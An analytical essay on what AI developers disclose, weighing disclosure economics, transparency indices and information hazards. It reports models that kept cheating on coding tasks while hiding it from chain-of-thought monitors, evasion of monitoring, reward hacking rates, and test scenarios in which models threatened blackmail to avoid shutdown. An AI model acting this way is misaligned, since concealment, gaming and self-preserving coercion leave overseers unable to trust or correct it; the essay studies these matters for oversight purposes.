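Overlap between training and test data makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, which wastes effort, but the error is a cautious one. In a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, overlap can make it look safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse those particular requests.

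### Training data and rewards

Different readers need different details from a list of training data. An author wants to know whether it includes a particular book. Someone testing for biological risks wants to know whether the developer removed papers on making viruses more infectious, because that affects which abilities to test for and how thoroughly. Neither can learn this from a statement that 15% of the data came from books.

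The author's complaint is about copyright. Such complaints can be serious and expensive (Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion), but a model trained on pirated novels is no more likely to give someone bad medical advice than one trained on licensed novels. Knowing where the data came from helps with safety when someone may have planted harmful examples in it. If investigators found that a website had published text designed to plant a backdoor in models, a developer's customers would want to know whether the developer had used text from that website.

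Releasing a model's weights doesn't answer these questions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

The behaviour a developer rewarded in training can matter as much as the training data. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers and customers can monitor this text for signs that an agent is about to cheat or break something. But if the developer rewarded reasoning that looked good, the model may have learned to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. OpenAI researchers found evidence of this in 2025 when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

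A company that relies on monitoring a model's visible reasoning has a strong interest in knowing whether the developer trained on that reasoning and, if so, how. The developer could disclose this fairly briefly. Test results can also help. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi quotes it, reports that in some tests the model evaded monitoring of its chain of thought better than GPT-6 Astra did. This is a reason to rely less on such monitoring, though it doesn't show whether training caused the change.

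Outsiders may soon learn more about OpenAI's training. The company has agreed to let Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, examine the claim that training didn't give its models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo plans to publish a report solely on training incentives.

### Safeguards

Measuring what each of a product's safeguards stops is more useful than listing them. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator, gives such measurements for two layers of protection, one that reviews the user's request and one that reviews the finished image. An automated grader judges each test image ten times to identify, by consensus, those that violate OpenAI's rules. OpenAI then reports what share of these images each layer caught, and what share the request layer caught but the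 image layer missed.

Adding this last figure to the image layer's share gives the total caught. If the image layer caught 90% and the request layer caught another 4%, the system would catch 94% and let 6% through. The request layer might catch 70% when measured alone, but the image layer would catch most of those too. A business that planned to use the generator with only one layer could see how much less it would catch. The percentages depend on the grader, however, because a violating image that the grader fails to recognise doesn't count as a miss.

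These percentages are less sensitive than a description of how the filters work, and they are also what most customers need.

### Models at work inside the company

Developers use their own models to write code, produce training data and test other models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that outsiders know too little about these uses. They count any model used in these ways as an internal deployment, even if the public can also use it. Other researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use, which would leave out a public chatbot that also edits the company's training code.

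The main worry is that a model with unintended goals, or one that has been tampered with, could do lasting damage. It might skew the results of safety research, put weaknesses into the company's software or plant harmful examples in the next model's training data. Customers of the next model could then be harmed by a model they never used.

Charnock and colleagues list questions for developers about their internal models' capabilities, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place and who governs their use. Some of the questions pass the relevance test easily:

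- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Do models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- Has anyone tested whether the model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it?

A regulator who learned that models worked unsupervised for days and that nobody reviewed most of their changes would have good reason to demand tighter controls. The paper also recommends a list of prohibited uses. This seems less valuable, because a regulator learns little from a ban unless somebody checks that staff and models obey it.

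Other items on the list would inform competitors as well as regulators. Charnock and colleagues want to know what share of the computing a company uses to run models goes to internal ones, since a sudden rise could mean that the company is automating its research. But rivals who saw the rise might speed up their own automation, so the paper recommends publishing only summaries and giving the exact figures to regulators, or to other outsiders under a nondisclosure agreement. Developers would report scores on a few tests of research and programming ability after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the most capable models may be close to the maximum on these tests, which would make the scores less informative over time.

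They also admit that their precautions can't fully protect a company's reputation, because what a regulator learns in confidence may alarm it. They reply that finding dangerous practices early is in the developer's own interest. This may be true of the company in the long run, but managers trying to release a model next month may disagree.

The case for these disclosures rests mostly on reasoning and a few precedents. In one encouraging precedent, David Rein of METR, an informed outsider, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that the company could then fix. He had direct access, though, so his success doesn't show that reading a summary would have been enough.

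### Incidents

Accident reports are useful to many people. The owner of a computer that an AI agent has broken into can look for damage and change the passwords. Other developers can check whether their own tests have the same flaw. Ryan reports that Anthropic hardened its testing environments after its own incidents and temporarily stopped running many tests that gave models internet access. A developer that learned of the flaw in time could make similar changes before it had an accident.

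It is hard to tell how many incidents there are. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit by California, whose attorney general says that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control". The figure is one side's allegation, and it depends heavily on what he counts as an incident.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and civil society, reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 developers disclose about the effects of their models. According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), the public knows more than ever about how people use these models and how the models might affect jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Estimating a risk requires information about both use and incidents, because 80 incidents in a thousand uses of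 an agent would indicate a much higher risk than 80 in a billion.

### Compute and architecture

The amount of computing used to make a model, or "compute", gives some indication of how capable the model is likely to be, and governments can use it to decide which models need closer attention. The energy and water used and the carbon emitted are a matter for environmental policy. The detailed architecture, which is how the network's parts fit together, mainly interests researchers and rivals.

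One design detail, whether a model was trained on another model's outputs, bears more directly on safety. Developers often make a small model this way from a larger one, and the small model can pick up the larger one's faults. Customers who know which larger model was used can test their own for any fault that people discover in the larger one.

OpenAI recently published a technical measurement that it had previously kept to itself, and gave safety as the reason. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes a post of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text or code, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then over *N* tokens

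log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p<sub>i</sub>*.

Lower log-perplexity means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the later model.

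Pachocki expects further dramatic abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, although Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he admits OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. He concedes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

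This disclosure is meant to help other developers and governments prepare, so it passes the relevance test in principle, but its use is limited for now. The test data came from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and a figure from another company's data wouldn't be comparable. Letting a model reason for longer can also make it more capable without changing its perplexity. Pachocki lists most of these weaknesses himself. The Vanguard USA found no sign in his post, or in the press coverage it consulted, that any other developer had agreed to the plan.

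### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure how much of this information companies publish. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one underlying a chatbot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third edition, from December 2025. It has 100 indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. A company gets one point for each indicator its disclosures satisfy.

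The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them, each on one flagship model. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers collected public information with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked by hand. The companies could clarify their practices before the scores became final.

The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

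The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in how the researchers measured it. They rewrote the indicators and made several stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. All four did badly, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Also, every company had submitted a report in 2024, and many used it to publish new information.

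Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only 2, so stricter indicators alone are unlikely to explain the larger drops. Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

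Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. By the relevance test, the gap on use and effects is probably worse for safety than the gap on architecture, because people can't respond to harms that nobody reports.

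Most companies published the results of tests for abilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often said little about their methods and gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test questions. That overlap affects how much readers can trust all the test scores, and usually only the developer has the data to check it.

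The scores are already old by industry standards. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) evaluated OpenAI on o3 and xAI on Grok 3, and both companies have since released several newer models. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. In mid-October, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results as the latest. A journal published the Stanford paper in 2026, so citations with that date refer to the same scores.

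### What the scores leave out

A high score on the index doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing water use adds as much to a company's score as disclosing tests for dangerous abilities. Only ten of the 100 indicators are listed under risks and the measures taken against them, so a company could in principle score 90 without satisfying any of those ten.

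Even a company that satisfied all ten might have published bad results, so its models' behavior has to be tested separately. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often models engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting a gap in a task's scoring to get a good score without doing the task. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although both developers were in the middle group for transparency. Grok 4.7, from the company with the joint lowest transparency score, fell between the two models at 50.9%.

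The ranking also depends on which behaviour Gray Swan tests. Google's Gemini 4 models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. These models are newer than those in the index, and a handful of companies is too few to establish whether openness and good behaviour tend to go together. But the results show that the two need to be measured separately.

The index also doesn't establish that disclosures are true. The researchers assess whether a company has given the information an indicator requires, without access to its training data or internal records. If a company misreported its tests in enough detail, it could earn the same points as an honest one.

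Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored these against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

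A framework is useful for safety if it lets readers predict what the company will do when a model turns out to be dangerous. Many are too vague for this. Companies write that they "may consider" pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and often don't specify who decides. When a company revises its framework without explaining the changes, outsiders also find it hard to tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Stelling and colleagues caution that their scores cover what companies have written down, which may not match what they do. A company might ignore a good framework or be more careful than a poor one requires.

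## Whether silence is evidence of danger

The evidence claim is that systems are dangerous more often when their developers withhold information about them. In the early 1980s, economists studying sellers of ordinary goods argued for a much stronger conclusion. Under certain conditions, every seller except the one with the worst product will reveal how good its product is, so buyers can conclude from a seller's silence that its product is the worst. "Silence" here means any failure to disclose, whatever the reason, including never having run a test.

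### The unravelling argument

Kevin C. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the argument with students' grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and employers see only the transcripts that students choose to show them. If only students with 3.8 or more show theirs, the rest average 2.9, and employers will assume about that of anyone without a transcript. Every silent student above 2.9 then does better by showing a transcript. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have the same reason to show theirs. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 stays silent.

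Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument for product quality in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. In AI, the developer with the safest model would publish its test results first, to stand out. The developer with the second safest would follow so that customers didn't assume its model was one of the worse ones, and so on down to the most dangerous.

In many real markets, sellers disclose much less than this. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the assumptions behind the result. For AI developers, they would be roughly these:

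- Safety is a single scale, on which everyone would rank the models in the same order.
- Each developer knows exactly how safe its own model is, and customers don't.
- Disclosure is free, and customers can check that it is true.
- Developers don't worry about how rivals will respond to what they disclose.
- Customers will pay something for any improvement in safety.
- Customers all want the same thing.
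- Customers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Everyone knows how safe models are in general, even if not which model is which.

AI developers meet few of these conditions. People disagree about whether a model that resists hijacking but helps with biological weapons is safer than one that is easily hijacked but refuses to help with them. Developers don't fully understand their own models. Most people who use a free chatbot have never compared safety results, so good results do little to attract them. Outsiders can't repeat many of the published tests, so a developer with an unsafe model can publish flattering figures instead of keeping quiet.

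Silence can still be a bad sign when some of these conditions fail. But developers with safe models may then have reasons to keep quiet too, and the more of them that do, the less an outsider can infer from silence.

### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In a simple version of his analysis, applied to AI, each developer's model has a safety score *x*. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and customers pay according to the score they expect a model to have. Disclosure costs *c*, in the same units. The cost might be an auditor's fee, or sales lost when rivals learn something useful.

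A developer publishes its score if *x* − *c* is at least what it would earn by keeping quiet. There is therefore a cutoff, *T*, at which the two options pay the same. Silent developers have scores between 0 and *T*, so they average *T*/2, and customers pay them that much:

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*.

If *c* is 0.2, every developer with a score below 0.4 stays silent, and their average score is 0.2. A developer at exactly 0.4 would earn 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by publishing, the same as by staying silent.

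| Cost of disclosure | Share of developers that stay silent | Average score of the silent | Average score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 | – |

Before knowing whether a developer will publish, an outsider would expect a score of 0.5. If disclosure reduces a developer's payoff by 0.1, silence is a very bad sign, because only the few developers with the lowest scores stay silent. If the reduction is 0.4, silence is only a slightly bad sign, and the few developers that publish are unusually safe. If it is 0.5 or more, no developer publishes, so silence gives no information about safety.

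Customers who care little about safety have the same effect as a high cost. If they pay only *k* times the expected score, the cutoff becomes 2*c*/*k*. With *c* at 0.2, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.4 raises the cutoff from 0.4 to 1, and every developer stays silent.

How much disclosure would hurt a firm also depends on the news. Kevin Smith points out that firms tend to withhold good news if it would help their competitors. A developer that had found a cheap way to stop jailbreaks might keep it quiet so that rivals couldn't copy it. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which firms might disclose only middling results, because the best ones would provoke someone else to harm them. If AI developers behaved this way, the silent ones would include some of the best as well as the worst. Careful developers may also withhold information for security reasons.

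### Developers with nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers might keep quiet even when disclosure wouldn't hurt their firm's future earnings. In his model, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

Suppose a share *p* of developers never tested their models, and the scores again run evenly from 0 to 1. Disclosure is free this time. A developer with a result publishes it if its score is above the average for all silent developers, so the cutoff *T* has to equal that average:

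*T* = [*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*T*²/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*], which gives *T* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

If a quarter of developers have no result, *T* is a third. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no result, 25 have bad results and hide them, and 50 publish. Half of the silent developers are hiding bad results, but a customer can't tell which ones.

The excuse of having no results becomes less plausible as testing becomes normal. If only 4% of developers lacked results, the cutoff and the average score of silent developers would both fall to 1/6. A small company that publishes nothing about biological risks may never have tested for them, but this is hard to believe of a large developer that has published such results for its last five models.

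Dye's model probably underestimates the risk from developers that don't test, because it treats them as average. A developer that never looks for a fault is unlikely to fix it, so untested AI systems may well be less safe than tested ones. If so, a silent developer is more likely to be unsafe than the model implies, even if it has nothing to hide.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another player, the receiver, or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one.

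If every sender showed the 3s, 4s and 5s and hid the 1s and 2s, the right guess after silence would be 1.5. A receiver who forgot about the sender's motives would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. If receivers were fully suspicious, even a sender with a 2 would want to show it.

Senders did show high numbers and hide low ones. How much they hid was closely related to the guesses they expected receivers to make, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of hidden numbers, at least until they had played repeatedly and seen the results. Senders were therefore right that they could get away with hiding low numbers.

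The players had money at stake but were playing a simple game, and people might reason better or worse about real products. A literature review by Brendel, which covers laboratory and field studies, concludes that buyers systematically fail to treat silence as a sign of bad quality, especially in more complex markets. AI is a complex market, and its customers get little of the feedback that helped the receivers, because most of them will never find out if a developer conceals a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

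Readers who aren't suspicious of silence also change which developers stay silent. Suppose disclosure is free, but readers assume that silent developers have an average score of 0.5. All developers below 0.5 will then stay silent, and their true average will be 0.25. They are safer on average than the worst developer, the only one that unravelling would leave silent, but only half as safe as readers assume.

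### Silence and broken promises

An invented example shows how much silence should change an outsider's estimate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers have an unsafe model. Of these, 90% say nothing about a certain test, but so do 60% of the 800 developers with safe models. Then 180 of the silent developers have unsafe models and 480 have safe ones, so the chance that a silent developer's model is unsafe is 180/660, or 27%. Silence is evidence of danger in this example, but it raises the estimate only from 20% to 27%. Publication changes the estimate more, lowering it to about 6%, because only 20 of the 340 developers that publish have unsafe models.

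Now suppose that all 1,000 developers had promised to publish, and that 50% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones broke the promise. Then 100 unsafe developers and 80 safe ones would have broken it, and a developer that broke its promise would have a 56% chance (100/180) of having an unsafe model.

Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as likely as safe ones to be silent, but five times as likely to break a promise to disclose their results. The initial odds of 1 to 4 that a developer is unsafe therefore become 1.5 to 4 after silence and 5 to 4 after a broken promise. A broken promise is stronger evidence because it has fewer innocent explanations. A developer that regarded its results as a trade secret, for example, could have declined to make the promise.

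Silence is a worse sign if the developer promised to publish, if it published the same kind of information last time, or if its competitors publish and it offers no explanation. If the whole industry withholds something, one more company doing so is hardly evidence of danger.

### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing used, and how the company had built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Researchers were annoyed, partly because the company had published many of these details for GPT-3. But OpenAI was open about withholding them, and it also published a system card that included harmful answers from early versions of the model. A developer has as much commercial reason to hide the size of a safe model as of a dangerous one, so the omissions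 were weak evidence of danger.

Google's case was different because it was among the companies that had promised the Biden White House they would publish reports for all significant new public models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a model card only weeks later. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reports that one AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

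According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, some people argued that Google hadn't broken its White House commitments, because they didn't require a company to publish a report on the day of release. The article counters that for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities at all. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching separate promises made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. A late report is less worrying than one that never appears, but by the time it is published, customers have already been exposed to any dangers it describes.

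OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It said the model didn't need one because it was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most advanced. Others can at least examine this explanation. The White House promise covered "significant" models, which left each company to decide what was significant. The following month, OpenAI opened a website for its safety test results.

OpenAI also updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with little more than brief release notes. In Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert took the update as a sign that OpenAI had become an ordinary product company and that safety was moving down its list of priorities, though he wasn't immediately worried about the safety changes themselves. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Transformer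 suggests that outside experts might have spotted the problem if they had known how OpenAI tested its models. This one case doesn't establish a pattern, since companies make many small updates quietly and most cause no trouble.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one the following month. It hadn't signed the White House commitments, though it had joined the more general promises in Seoul. Researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. By then there was better evidence about xAI's safeguards than a missing document, because the day before the launch its chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in public.

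No developer in these cases turned out to be hiding a test result that showed catastrophic danger. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders wouldn't know about a result that a developer had successfully hidden.

### Changes that developers don't mention

As of 2026, the best evidence on selective silence concerns developers' safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how often developers change their commitments without telling readers. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Seven of the developers had at least two labelled versions to compare.

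Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, who had to act or how binding it was. He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about each change. An account might announce the change, mention the type of commitment without the details, or omit it.

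For eight of the pairs, the developer had published an account. Readers could fully identify only 140 of the 392 material changes in those pairs from the accounts. Another 134 were partly announced, and 118 (30%) were left out completely. If the partly announced changes count as silent, the silent share is 64%.

Google DeepMind, for example, used to define a dangerous ability in AI research partly by whether a model substantially accelerated progress compared with 2020–2024 rates, for instance by doubling it. The new definition refers only to "historical rates" and gives no figure, although the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened some commitments in its February 2026 revision, but didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

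Developers were more often silent about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. By Zhu's stricter count, they were silent about 130 of 187 changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment (70%), compared with 28 of 54 that strengthened one (52%). The evidence claim predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small. Leaving aside new commitments, 78% of all these changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share was 82% among the silent changes and 69% among the announced ones. A reader who finds an unannounced change should therefore be only slightly more inclined to think that it weakened a commitment.

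xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Yet about 65% of its changes to existing commitments weakened them, a smaller share than among the developers that did publish accounts. A company that never explains anything gives readers no way to tell which changes it would rather they missed.

The study has important weaknesses. Zhu was the only human coder, and he checked his work with versions of Claude, which is made by one of the developers in the study. In a small sample, two other Claude models agreed with him 94% of the time on whether an account mentioned a change at all, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate full from partial announcements. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64%. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone hid changes deliberately, since the people who write a summary may simply be proudest of what they added. A weaker commitment doesn't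 by itself make a model more dangerous, because a company may keep its old precautions or drop a useless one.

### Comparing transparency with safety ratings

If secretive developers were less safe, companies with low transparency scores should tend to have low safety ratings, and at first glance they do. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gives an expert panel's grades for nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

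The ranking looks a lot like the one in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral also scored below Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

But the safety grades depend partly on transparency. Ten of the 37 indicators in the *AI Safety Index* are about information sharing, more than in any other category. The other categories, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, also depend on what the panel can find out. An earlier edition also used a survey, but answering a survey is another form of disclosure. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies completed the survey.

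Suppose two companies each run eight good safety tests, but one publishes all eight and the other publishes two. A panel that sees only published tests will give the first company a higher safety grade, even though both were equally careful. Comparing these grades with transparency scores would be circular, since the more open company would appear safer only because disclosure raises both scores.

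The panel may still be right to give low grades for missing information, because a company that hasn't shown it assesses risks hasn't met its burden of proof. But those grades can't serve as independent evidence that secretive companies are dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

A fair test of whether silence is evidence of danger would need a measure of safety that doesn't depend on what companies disclose, such as how every company's models behave when the same outsiders test them. Gray Swan's figures on reward hacking are one such measure, but they cover too few companies to settle the question for the whole industry. The test should also compare similarly capable models, because the companies with the most capable models have more dangers to report and more staff to write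 the reports.

According to Axios, reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. Three of these companies also received the three highest overall grades. Because nearly all the leading companies retreated from the same promise, outsiders can learn little from this about which company is the most dangerous, but they have less reason to rely on the promises that remain.

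### The penalty for candour

Developers that disclose bad news can look worse than those that say nothing. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. It described a test in which the model, working for a fictional company, read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it with a newer system and was having an affair. Testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation. Goldman recounts that it frequently threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer shut it down.

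Headlines said that the model would scheme and blackmail people, but few emphasized that the testers had designed the scenario to force it to choose between manipulation and being shut down. Some commentators said the results had made them distrust both Claude and Anthropic. An Anthropic manager had told Goldman before the launch that the company wanted to encourage a "race to the top" on safety, but Goldman thought the reaction could make other companies less forthcoming.

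The alarm was unfair to Anthropic because rival models were mostly no less likely to behave this way. The next month Anthropic published results from a similar scenario for 16 models by several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. These were Anthropic's own tests, again in an artificial situation that left the models few options, and they don't establish how often the models would blackmail a real person. But someone who switched from Claude to a competitor because of the headlines in May would have gained little or no safety.

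In the cost model, a penalty like this deters disclosure, particularly by a developer with an embarrassing result. More developers then keep quiet, including some with fairly safe models. An alarming report can also put customers off the whole industry. Dranove and Jin say this is why no cigarette manufacturer wants to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand is less harmful than others. A developer whose model blackmailed people less often than its rivals' models might keep quiet for the same reason.

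## When withholding information prevents harm and when it causes harm

Withholding information can change how much harm a developer's model does, whether or not outsiders can infer anything from the developer's silence. The causal claim is that secrecy increases this harm, but sometimes secrecy clearly reduces it, because some of the people most eager to read a document would want to misuse it.

### Information that helps attackers

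The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper and sorted these hazards by how they cause harm. In a data hazard, specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, let someone do what they otherwise couldn't. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. In an attention hazard, the facts are already public, but an expert's interest in them shows a malicious reader which ones matter.

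A report on a biological evaluation could help someone cause harm in three ways. The test questions and the model's correct answers might amount to a tutorial. A description of the attack the testers had in mind could give someone a plan. A malicious reader would learn which model to use, and for what, even from a remark that the model is unusually good at one stage of the work. A developer can avoid most of this risk by publishing the model's score, the experts' score and an outline of the method, and showing the questions only to specialists. Reports on hacking ability raise a similar problem when a model has found a new software flaw, because a full description of the flaw would endanger everyone who runs the software until they install a fix.

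Withholding information works badly when people who need it can't get it. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers about bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. Public health laboratories wanted the details so they could watch for similar viruses in the wild, but nobody had a working system for sharing them only with those laboratories. The following March the board dropped its objection to revised versions of the papers, and the journals published both.

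Descriptions of safeguards can also help people evade them. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on preventing AI-generated child abuse images, write that offenders work together to get round safeguards, and that developers usually describe their safety mechanisms only in general terms. They count this lack of detail among the field's difficulties, though it seems a sensible precaution. Outsiders can't easily run their own tests instead, because deliberately generating such images is illegal in the United States. The police are allowed to test models this way but often lack the money or expertise. Reporting hotlines are allowed to hold the images but not to generate them for testing. Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions run such tests securely.

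Publishing test questions makes the test unreliable, though it rarely hurts anyone directly. Models may learn the answers in training, and a developer that knows exactly how its model will be scored can improve the score without improving the model.

Secrecy can also protect the model itself. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, so developers have a good safety reason not to publish how they guard the weights. A rival can make a rougher copy by training its own model on the original's outputs. This costs the developer money, but it is a safety problem only if the rival is more careless or if the fear of being copied makes everyone hurry. Developers sometimes have both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and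 included competitive advantage among its reasons.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have heard many of these arguments before and tend to distrust them. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a good military code. The best known is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

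The key is a secret, such as a random number, that encrypts and decrypts the messages. A common size is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> keys. An attacker who knew the cipher perfectly and tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it in seconds. The design is much harder to keep secret, because many people have worked on it and every device contains a copy. Replacing it could take years.

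"Security by obscurity" is the practice of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) set out the case against it and ask how much of that case applies to AI. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to hiding as the main defence because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it. An attacker may find the flaw while the owner feels safe and doesn't look for it.

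Publishing a design also brings in people who will look for flaws. NIST, the US standards agency, chooses new ciphers through competitions. Every entrant must publish a full description, and cryptographers spend several rounds trying to break the candidates. Programmers express the hope behind this as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that openness helps only if people actually study the code and the developers fix any flaws found.

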